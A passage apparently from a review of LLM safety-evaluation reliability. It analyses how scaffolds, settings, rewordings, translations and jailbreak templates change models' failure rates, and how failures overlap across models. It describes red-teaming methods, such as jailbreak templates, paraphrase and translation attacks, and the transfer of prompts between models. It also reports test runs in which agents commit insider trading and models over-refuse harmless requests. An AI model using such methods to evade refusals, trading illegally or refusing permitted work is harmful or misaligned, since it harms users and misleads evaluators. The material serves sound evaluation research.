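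*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports G = 0.251 for the composite of its four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The point estimate would mean that only about a quarter of the variance in composite scores reflects differences between models that would carry over to other conditions. But the interval is too wide to tell whether a ranking by composite score is worthless or good enough for many purposes. This uncertainty isn't surprising with six models and four benchmarks.

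Gringras claims that nobody should base a release decision on this composite alone, which follows from the width of the interval. The study does not prove the stronger claim that composite safety scores are unreliable. But a company would need evidence that its score generalises before relying on it, and this study provides none.

### Limits of the scaffolding study

The study covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds change how much a model helps with weapons or hacking, or whether it deceives people. He wrote simple versions of the scaffolds, each with its own internal prompts, so the results apply to those combinations of scaffold and prompts and may not hold for commercial ones. In a small trial with 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with his map-reduce scaffold, but only 4 points with a version built with the LangChain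 toolkit, which includes the original question in every call.

Each model also answered each question only once per condition, so the data can't separate consistent failures from chance ones. A configuration error limited the scaffolded responses to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) instead of the planned 2,048. Answers the software could not read counted as failures, which affected Opus in particular. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of its multiple-choice responses were unreadable, and excluding them reduces its loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

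The study also has a conflict of interest, because Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6 and the Wald statistic falls from 493.2 to 314.9, so neither result depends on Opus alone. Subtler biases could remain, and Gringras asks for a replication with software built by a different model.

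### Ordinary test settings

Much smaller changes than adding a scaffold can also interact with the model. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), a preprint from May, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. It varied the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. One scoring method used the model's written answer, and the other used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across five benchmarks, this gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

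For the four benchmarks that allow written answers, Li and colleagues divided the variance in scores as follows. "Settings" covers the separate effects of wording, randomness and worked examples.

| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Interactions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
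| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

Interactions made up the largest share of the variance on every benchmark, but not all of them involved the model. The column also includes two interactions between settings, such as wording with the number of examples. Li and colleagues treat the division as a rough guide. A different way of assigning the overlapping variance cut the settings' share on ToxiGen from 26.6% to 7.7%.

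The settings often changed which model scored better. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations of settings contradicted the majority verdict for one pair of models. On XSTest, the three models ranked in all six possible orders, or in five without the most random output setting. Part of the TruthfulQA result came from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. With written answers alone, the largest share of contradictory settings was 36%, and with probabilities alone there were no reversals.

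These counts give a lead of one question the same weight as a lead of fifty, so models with similar abilities will easily swap ranks. The average ToxiGen scores, for instance, were 81%, 80% and 76%. Chance may explain some of the reversals, although the order on TruthfulQA stayed the same when Li and colleagues repeated four of the settings on three subsets of the questions.

An audit of the test software found eight errors, the worst of which cut off the end of long prompts, so the question sometimes never reached the model. Fixing them changed individual scores by up to 51 points. Yi's average rose by 3.5 points, while the other two models' averages fell by 1 point or less. The errors had caused some of what looked like an interaction between Yi and certain prompts.

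These results may not fully apply to larger models. In a smaller test, the range of scores across four settings on XSTest was 35 points for Qwen-2.5-7B but 7 for the 32-billion-parameter version, and the range narrowed similarly for Yi. On TruthfulQA, however, the range grew with size in both families, from 49 to 63 points for Qwen, so the larger models were not consistently less sensitive to settings.

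### When the tested model matters most

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its method is meant to let organisations such as Norwegian public agencies compare models in languages that have no safety benchmark. An auditor model follows a written scenario in a conversation with the model under test, and a third model judges how serious any failure was. The average over the scenarios gives a score from 0 to 100.

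They tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, from 4 to 35 billion parameters, on eight Norwegian scenarios. Each size came in a normal version and one whose tendency to refuse had been stripped out. The identity of the tested model was the largest factor, with a partial eta squared of 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. This statistic compares each factor only with the variance that no factor explains:

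$$\eta^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

$SS$ is the sum of squares, the variation attributed to each source. Because the denominator leaves out the other factors, the values can add up to more than 1. As shares of the total variation, they are very roughly 39% for the tested model, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained.

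Those figures can't show whether models differ in which prompts they fail on. Gautam and colleagues used one fixed set of scenarios and estimated only main effects, so their analysis has no share for prompts, and any interaction between the model and the other factors falls mainly into the unexplained share. Including models altered not to refuse might have inflated the tested model's share, but differences in model size must have mattered too, because the results were similar when the normal and altered versions were analysed separately.

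Their second experiment does show differences between prompt types. They compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with ten runs of each. At 4 billion parameters, Borealis scored 14.2 points higher overall, 24.0 points higher on healthcare and 10.6 higher on safety, but the two scored about the same on language. At 27 billion, Borealis had the most serious failures in fewer conversations overall (15.3% against 22.8%), but its rate in the language category was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma 3's. That reversal probably comes from three or four conversations, so it is weak evidence that the models' ranking really changes between categories.

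### Why the shares differ so much

The three studies calculated the interaction's share of different totals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used the variance of single responses, while Li and colleagues used the variance of scores averaged over nearly 300 questions. Averaging makes the interaction's share much larger, as in the hypothetical grid of ten models. The scaffolding study's sycophancy results include 20 average scores, one for each of five models under four conditions, and both kinds of share can be calculated from the published rates.

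| | Share of variance in single responses | Share of variance in the 20 averages |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.5% | 79% |
| Scaffold | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 1.1% | 20% |
| Variation within cells | 94.3% | – |

In both columns, the interaction includes the 35.6-point difference between what map-reduce did to Opus and what it did to Llama 4.

The choice of prompts has an equally strong effect. On the direct calls in the scaffolding study, differences between benchmarks account for about 21% of the variance in single responses. That share would drop to about 3% without the sycophancy questions, which models failed far more often than the other questions. The large share therefore mostly reflects the decision to include one hard benchmark. Gringras added it after discovering that the questions he had originally registered as a sycophancy test measured factual knowledge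 instead.

The choice of models matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues picked three models of similar size and ability, so differences between models explained only 1.8% of the variance on ToxiGen. Had they added a much weaker model, that share would probably have grown even if the settings had the same effects. Gautam and colleagues chose models that were further apart, but when they used a version of GPT-5 as the auditor asking the questions, it pushed even the safer models into failing, and the gaps between those models largely vanished.

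A variance share from one study is therefore a poor guide to the share in another set of models and prompts. Percentage-point differences between specific models on specific prompts transfer more easily if the test conditions are the same. Even then, a result like Opus's 17-point loss on sycophancy applies only to one version of the model, in one scaffold, with one question format.

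## Do different models fail on the same prompts?

Two models with the same failure rate may fail on the same prompts or on entirely different ones, and testers can only find out by comparing their results prompt by prompt. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected data that allow this comparison in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from three families: Gemma (2, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama (3 and 8 billion) and Qwen (7 and 14 billion).

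The prompts came from four public collections. The largest, xTRam1, supplied 3,600, some of them harmless requests and others prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, supplied 1,224 ordinary requests. A second injection dataset, from deepset, supplied 656 prompts, and AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful instructions, supplied 520. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but most of those were injections.

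Every model answered every prompt once. A response counted as a failure if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged that it complied with a malicious intent. After excluding 56 responses that got no clear label, 1,535 of the remaining 41,944 (3.66%) were failures. Failure rates ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 27B.

Two people also labeled 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with one of them on 95.4% of these pairs and with the other on 92.6%, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. They agreed less about the harmful responses. The published figures imply that one person agreed with 138 of the judge's 163 harmful labels and the other with only 94. Harmful responses were four times as common in this sample as in the whole corpus, so the sample doesn't directly show how many of the 1,535 harmful labels are correct.

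### Independent and nested failures

At least one of the seven models failed on each of 509 prompts. Of these prompts, 159 caused exactly one model to fail, and 18 (3.5%) caused all seven to fail. Mishra and colleagues conclude that failures depend on the model, since so few prompts caused every model to fail.

The 3.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. Qwen 14B failed on only about 90 prompts, so all seven models could have failed together on at most about 90. The counts are easier to interpret alongside two extreme cases with the same failure rates.

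In one extreme, the models fail independently. If $p_m$ is the failure rate of model $m$, the expected number of prompts with at least one failure is

$$6000 \times \left[1 - \prod_{m=1}^{7}(1-p_m)\right] \approx 6000 \times (1 - 0.771) \approx 1370$$

At the other extreme, the failures are perfectly nested, so when one model fails on a prompt, every model with a higher failure rate fails on it too. Gemma 27B, which has the highest failure rate, would then fail on every prompt that any model fails on, and the total would be 6,000 × 6.19%, or about 370 prompts.

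| Models that fail on the prompt | Independent | Independent, but only within 516 prompts | Perfectly nested | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1,370 | 509 | 370 | 509 |
| Exactly one | 1,230 | 48 | 53 | 159 |
| All seven | under 1 | under 1 | 90 | 18 |
| All three Gemma models, no others | 1 | 41 | 120 | 43 |

The observed total of 509 is much closer to the nested case than to the independent one, so some prompts must be harder than others for models in general. This is partly because harmless requests rarely lead to harmful responses. But even if all the failures fell on the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious, independent failures among those would still give about 1,250 prompts with at least one failure. Independent failures would give a total of 509 only if they were confined to about 516 prompts and the other 5,484 were safe for every model. Even then, too few prompts would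 make exactly one model fail and too few would make all seven fail, so a simple division into hard and easy prompts doesn't explain the data.

The failures aren't perfectly nested either. Gemma 27B, the least safe model, failed on about 371 prompts, so there were at least 138 other prompts on which it passed and a safer model failed. Differences in the models' overall safety and the prompts' overall difficulty can't explain this pattern unless chance also plays a part.

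On average, three models failed on each of the 509 prompts. Exactly one model failed on each of 159 prompts, which make up 31% of the total but only 10% of the harmful responses. So when one of these models gave a harmful response, at least one other usually failed on the same prompt.

Some of the apparent disagreement may be chance, since each model answered each prompt only once. Suppose seven identical models each fail half the time on some prompt. In a single run, there is a 1/128 chance that all seven fail and a 98% chance that some fail and others don't, which would make the models look different. Mishra and colleagues don't state the temperature, so we can't tell how much the responses would vary between runs. Scattered mistakes by the judge also make models appear to disagree. Both effects push the counts toward what we would see if the models failed independently, so the evidence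 for shared difficulty is stronger than the evidence for failures peculiar to one model. A judge that repeatedly mislabels responses to the same prompt would have the opposite effect.

Newer commercial models also fall between the two extremes. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a test of three models on 480 adversarial prompts, judged mainly by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 4.5 Opus failed on 59.2%, Gemini 3 Pro on 73.3% and the third model on about 62%, inferred from the overall rate. All three failed on the same 200 prompts, compared with about 129 if the failures were independent and a maximum of 284 if they were nested. All three models failed on such a large share mainly because these prompts were much harder, not because the models were more alike.

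### Measuring overlap when failure rates differ

Unequal failure rates also complicate comparisons between two models. One common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of prompts on which both models fail by the number on which at least one does. Qwen 14B fails on 1.5% of prompts and Gemma 27B on 6.19%, so their index can't exceed 1.5/6.19, or 0.24, even if Gemma fails on every prompt that Qwen does. The percentage of prompts on which two models get the same verdict can be high even when their failures are unrelated. These two would agree on 92.5% of prompts by chance, since both are nearly always safe.

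Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + p_1p_2$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of prompts on which both models pass or both fail, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if the models failed independently. Independent failures give $k = 0$, but the maximum $k$ depends on the failure rates. At Qwen's and Gemma's failure rates, $c_{\text{obs}}$ would be 95.3% and $k$ only about 0.38 even if Gemma failed on every prompt that Qwen failed on.

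*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the observed rate at which every model fails by the rate expected under independence. This works reasonably well for a few models with high error rates. For the seven-model corpus, the ratio is about 90 million because the product of seven small rates is almost zero. Giving the observed count alongside the independent and nested values seems more informative. All seven models failed on 18 prompts, a fifth of the 90 possible if their failures were fully nested.

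Independence is a debatable baseline. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) use it in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* because what is hard for one group of models may be easy for another, or for people. In one of their datasets, three commercial sentiment classifiers had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. All three were wrong on 6.5% of the texts, compared with the 0.3% expected if their errors were independent.

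Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the measured correlation depends on this choice. They fitted an item response model to the answers of 72 language models, estimating each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once the baseline included difficulty, most of the excess correlation between models shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But the difficulty estimates come from the same models being compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the method attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty, and the excess correlation disappeared. It returned as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

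So the right baseline depends on the question. If a company wants a second model to catch the first one's failures, it should compare the rate of shared failures with the rate expected if the models failed independently, because a shared failure does the same damage whatever its cause. A developer who wants to know whether a model family has its own weakness needs to account for how difficult the prompts are, using models from outside the family as well as within it.

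### Are failures shared within families?

All three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts that no other model failed. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the training data and methods that models in a family share, but the 43 prompts are weak evidence of a family effect because the Gemma models also had the three highest failure rates. Without a family effect, the table gives 41 such prompts if failures are independent within a group of 516 hard prompts, and 120 if they are nested.

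Models from the same family are modestly more likely to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 and 2.2 percentage points. Sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the first set, the only one where the researchers could check this. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies, and Goel and colleagues found a similar trend. These agreement rates don't transfer directly to safety tests, because there is only one way to be wrong when the label is either safe or unsafe.

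Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than which company made the models. They measured how well a compression program could use patterns shared by two models' open-ended texts, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. The excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 is chance. Their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions may account for some of the excess.

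Other comparisons found little sign that models from the same family make more similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated strongly, but no more strongly within families than between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. For safety failures, *Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports Jaccard indices of 0.48 to 0.55 between three Claude models, and 0.53 to 0.56 between those models and two from Meta and Mistral. Since the Jaccard index depends on failure rates, these figures don't rule out a family effect.

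A model family's behavior can also change from one generation to the next. *Code Red!* (2025) found that on harmful programming requests, the first Gemma models gave more harmful information than Gemma 2 and refused outright more often.

### Separate training runs

Models in a family may share training data, safety training or a base model (the model before safety training). Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the data and the base model in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, from three training runs on each of 25 datasets. Runs on the same dataset differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

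They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusals. A failure was any coherent response that the judge didn't label a refusal. They then correlated the failure rates of each pair of models across the prompts and corrected for sampling noise with

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

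where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model's failure rates are between two halves of its responses.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable failures that carry over | Same most effective jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

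A reliable failure is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. How much models' failures overlapped depended heavily on whether they shared a base model, but little on whether they shared the data. Even when two new training runs reused one of the original seeds, the new models' results correlated at only about 0.84 with the original model's and with each other's. The three Gemma models have different sizes, so they presumably come from separate runs, and shared data may not explain much of their overlap. Shared safety training still could, because Chang and colleagues gave all 150 models the same safety training and so didn't test its effect.

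Some of the jailbreak prompts combined 300 requests with 91 templates, so Chang and colleagues could subtract the main effects of each template and each request within every model. After this subtraction, the difference in correlation between model pairs that shared a base model and pairs that shared only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Largely the same templates and requests were dangerous for models from separate runs, but the dangerous combinations overlapped much less.

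The judge missed many refusals, so its estimate of the average failure rate, 52.8%, was too high. A human check lowered it to about 28%. When human labels were used for four of the models, those with the same base model still resembled each other more than those with different base models. It is unknown whether this pattern holds for much larger models.

### Prompt sets chosen on one model

Testers often collect prompts that have already defeated some model and use them on others. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a systematic version that selects prompts from a large pool using a few development models, then tests them on newer models and other families. Such prompts can work well because difficulty is partly shared across models. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often defeated one model and found that they defeated a model trained on different data 92% as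 often.

But a set chosen this way can miss another model's failures. In the seven-model corpus, 509 prompts defeated at least one model. A team that kept only the prompts that defeated Gemma 27B would have lost at least 138 of them, and one that kept only those that defeated Qwen 14B would have lost about 419. Some of those losses may reflect chance in a single run, but the attack rankings of Chang and colleagues, based on 20 responses per prompt, also changed between models. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model trained separately on the same data, compared with 2% on a model with the same base. A developer who trains a new base model should therefore look for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones.

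Selecting prompts because one model fails on them also makes comparisons unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail consistently on 100 of 6,000 prompts, and 50 of these prompts are the same for both models. On a test made of A's 100 failures, A fails every time and B only half the time, although they fail equally often on the full set. A test made of B's failures would favor A by the same amount.

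## Which changes in wording, language or settings make one model fail and not another?

Most safety tests put each harmful request to a model in a single English wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (August 2026) measured what testing only one wording misses in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 requests covering physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence from two public collections and prepared each in five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical version.

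Five models from 2024 and 2025 received the same 1,850 prompts at temperature 0. Translation software produced three of the four rewordings, because it doesn't refuse harmful text as a language model might. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect versions, although it was also one of the models tested. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, counted a response as a failure if it contained harmful content of practical use.

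| Failure rate (%) | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's failure rate by 5.9 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.1, which is a crossover interaction.

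### Testing one rewording at a time

Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original using McNemar's test. It ignores requests that had the same outcome in both forms and checks whether the others split evenly between the two directions. For GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, 24 requests went from safe to unsafe and 2 went from unsafe to safe. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be

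$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{26}{0}+\binom{26}{1}+\binom{26}{2}}{2^{26}} \approx 0.00001$$

Four rewordings and five models make 20 tests, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Six tests remained significant. Five showed a decrease in the failure rate, and one showed an increase, for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese.

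The other 14 tests don't show that those rewordings were harmless. In half of the 20 tests, the outcome changed for about 26 requests or fewer, and the test could reliably detect an effect only if roughly 78% or more of those changes went in the same direction.

Some of the decreases may not be improvements in safety either. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests but only 58.6% of the Chinese ones. If few responses counted as both a refusal and a failure, the share that were neither rose from about 14% to 34%. The study cut off every response at 256 tokens, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could hide harmful content late in a long answer. DeepSeek-V3's decrease on indirect requests looks more like a real improvement, since its refusals rose from 77.3% to 85.7%. But the judge found that only 82.4% of the indirect versions kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94%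 for the other rewordings.

### Why a union over forms must rise

The average failure rate hardly changed, but different requests failed in different forms. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a union, which counts a request as a failure if the model gives an unsafe response to any of its five forms. Adding another form can never lower the union rate. The rate is at least as high as that of the worst single form, and the two are equal only if every request that fails in any form also fails in the worst one. If failures were independent across forms, the union rate would be much higher, by the same calculation as for Mishra and colleagues' seven models.

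| | Worst single form (%) | Observed union (%) | Union if independent (%) | Gap between union and worst form (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 16.8 | 37 | 3.3 (1.6–5.1) |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 12.4 | 26 | 5.4 (3.2–7.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 20.5 | 53 | 5.4 (3.0–7.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 27.8 | 42 | 12.9 (9.5–15.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 58 | 5.1 (3.0–6.8) |

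For 13.0% of the 370 requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded safely to the original but unsafely to some other form. An average would hide this and make rewording appear to improve safety, because the model's failure rate was lower on every rewording than on the original. For the other models, the share of requests that went from safe to unsafe was between 5.4% and 9.2%. Counting only requests that got a safe response in the original form, the shares range from about 6% to 15%.

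The union can't shrink as forms are added, so an increase alone proves nothing. Zhou and colleagues made the comparison stricter by subtracting the worst single form instead of the original, but the gap still can't be negative, so an interval above zero is weak evidence. The size of the gap is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's union is about halfway between the nested and independent values, while the other four models' unions are much closer to the nested value.

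Their more useful check was to test whether random variation could explain the new failures. They sent the original wording of every request to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times each and counted a request as failed if any run failed. Although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text, no label changed for either model, so repetition alone produced new failures on 0 of 370 requests, with a 95% interval reaching 1.0%. Rewording had produced new failures on 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

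Random variation at temperature 0 is a poor explanation for those two models. The researchers didn't measure that variation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. At the higher temperatures that users often encounter, more requests would probably fail in at least one form. But repeated runs of a single wording would also produce new failures, so the study doesn't show how much of the total would come from wording.

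A noise floor also doesn't show whether the judge misreads particular responses. GPT-4o judged 250 of the responses as a check, and the published figures imply that it agreed with 14 of Claude's 21 unsafe labels. If the other seven were all false alarms that fell at random, about 11% of requests would look like new failures across four rewordings, as large as most of the measured effects. A blind check by a person gives more reason to trust Claude, because the person's labels for 185 responses agreed closely with Claude's (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was also high for the Chinese and mixed responses.

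Changes in meaning explain little of the effect. When the researchers counted only rewordings that kept the original intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. But Claude judged both the intent and the failures, so the two judgments aren't independent.

On average, testing one form chosen at random found 53% of the requests in the union, testing two found 73% and testing three found 85%. Zhou and colleagues suggest planning to test about three forms. Five forms find 100% by definition, so these percentages don't measure the failures that a sixth form would reveal.

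### Harmless requests and the same rewordings

Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't. For between 6% and 18% of these prompts, models answered the original wording but refused at least one other version.

| | New failures, harmful requests (%) | New refusals, harmless requests (%) |
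|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

When a request is close to the line between refusal and compliance, rewording it can tip it either way. This explains the new refusals better than the idea that rewording simply weakens refusal, which would make them rare. Models also differ in which error becomes more common. DeepSeek-V3 gained about three times as many refusals as failures, while GPT-4o-mini gained more failures than refusals. However, the harmful and harmless requests cover different topics, and the researchers measured the noise floor only on the harmful ones.

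### Many rewordings of very few prompts

In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training program spent five days testing 14 models on 26 kinds of rewording, from typing errors and formatting to changes of tone and hypothetical framing. They measured dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. A rewording's effect on one model or test rarely carried over to another. The participants also found no sign that more capable models were more consistent, or that changes of tone or framing mattered more than typing errors, although they had expected both.

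The project started from only seven prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four runs per rewording. On a yes-or-no measure, one response changes the rate by 25 percentage points, so the results can't distinguish a small effect from none. Even a clear effect might hold only for the two or three prompts tested. The sycophancy scores are slightly more informative because, for almost every model, they changed more when the testers reworded a prompt than when they repeated the original.

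One rewording, hypothetical framing, did consistently make sycophancy worse. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models largely produced that trend. With 26 rewordings and three tests, there were 78 chances to find a pattern, and the participants worried that they were picking out a favorable one.

### A published test prompt

Repeating one scenario many times gives more precise figures for that scenario. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested models on a scenario in which an AI agent can commit insider trading, and counted a run as a failure if the model made the illegal trade. A companion post, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, describes 36 wordings that changed names, sentence structure or punctuation but kept the central dilemma. Three models never failed on one wording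 but failed 70% to 88% of the time on another. The gap between the best and worst wordings will naturally be wider with 36 wordings than with five, so this range isn't comparable with the August results.

*Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, January 2026) examined how models behave when the wording is close to the exact text of that scenario, which other researchers had published in November 2023. The team wrote 200 versions with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They gave each version to each model 100 times. A fuller account from the same foundation, Aithos, is *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*.

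Claude Sonnet 4 never failed. Llama 2 failed more often as the prompt got longer, and it failed on the published text about as often as on other prompts of that length. Qwen 3 failed on about 31% of runs with the published text and about as often with versions of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 failed on more than 85% of runs with the published text and close to none with the much shorter versions. Its failure rate on the remaining versions was high on average but varied widely.

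A team would conclude that Llama 3.3 nearly always commits insider trading if it tested only the published text, and that it never does if it tested only a short version. The experiment is strong evidence that one scenario can have very different failure rates at different lengths, but it doesn't separate length from content. A much shorter version may leave out details that put pressure on the model to trade, even if its basic meaning is the same.

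### Ten languages

Chinese was the only language besides English in the August study. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper from May, used MultiJail, a collection of 315 prompts, each in ten languages. It tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) at up to four settings for the randomness of the output, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration gave ten responses to every prompt in every language, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

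GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or less counted as a failure. Failures included refusals that gave away some useful harmful detail.

Earlier research gave reason to expect the most failures in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. GPT models often followed that pattern. But English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Several configurations share a model, so these 22 results aren't independent. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16.

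Grok failed on 22.0% of responses in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model could look safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request, so Zhang and colleagues had another model check responses in four languages for signs of incomprehension. It flagged about 1.8% of Grok's responses in those languages, with the highest rate, about 4%, in Javanese. Removing all the flagged responses changed each language's failure rate by less than one percentage point.

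A bias in the judge could also make English look worse, for instance if GPT-5.2 missed harmful content in Bengali. The judge's agreement with the human evaluators did vary by language, although that check covered only 30 responses per language. But the same bias would affect every model family, so it can't easily explain why GPT and Grok showed opposite patterns.

To separate the possible sources of a failure, the researchers fitted an item response model:

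$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The overall safety of model $j$ is $\theta_j$, the difficulty of prompt $i$ in English is $\beta_i$, and the general difficulty of language $L$ is $\gamma_L$. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply prompt $i$ separates safer models from less safe ones. The interaction term $\delta_{jL}$ is the extra safety or weakness of model $j$ in language $L$, and it was mostly negative outside English for GPT and Claude and positive for Grok and DeepSeek. The other interaction term, $\tau_{iL}$, is the extra difficulty of prompt $i$ in language $L$ for all models.

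The equation has no term for a weakness that one model has on one prompt in one language, so it treats such failures as noise. It also predicted the responses of new model families less well than a lookup of how often other families were safe on the same prompt in the same language. When Zhang and colleagues left a family out of the fit, the lookup scored 0.863 and the equation 0.834, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

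Some of the largest values of $\tau$ came from bad translations. Among the 50 most extreme prompts, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found six severe mistranslations. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car. But translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variance in $\tau$ overall. The speakers also examined 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

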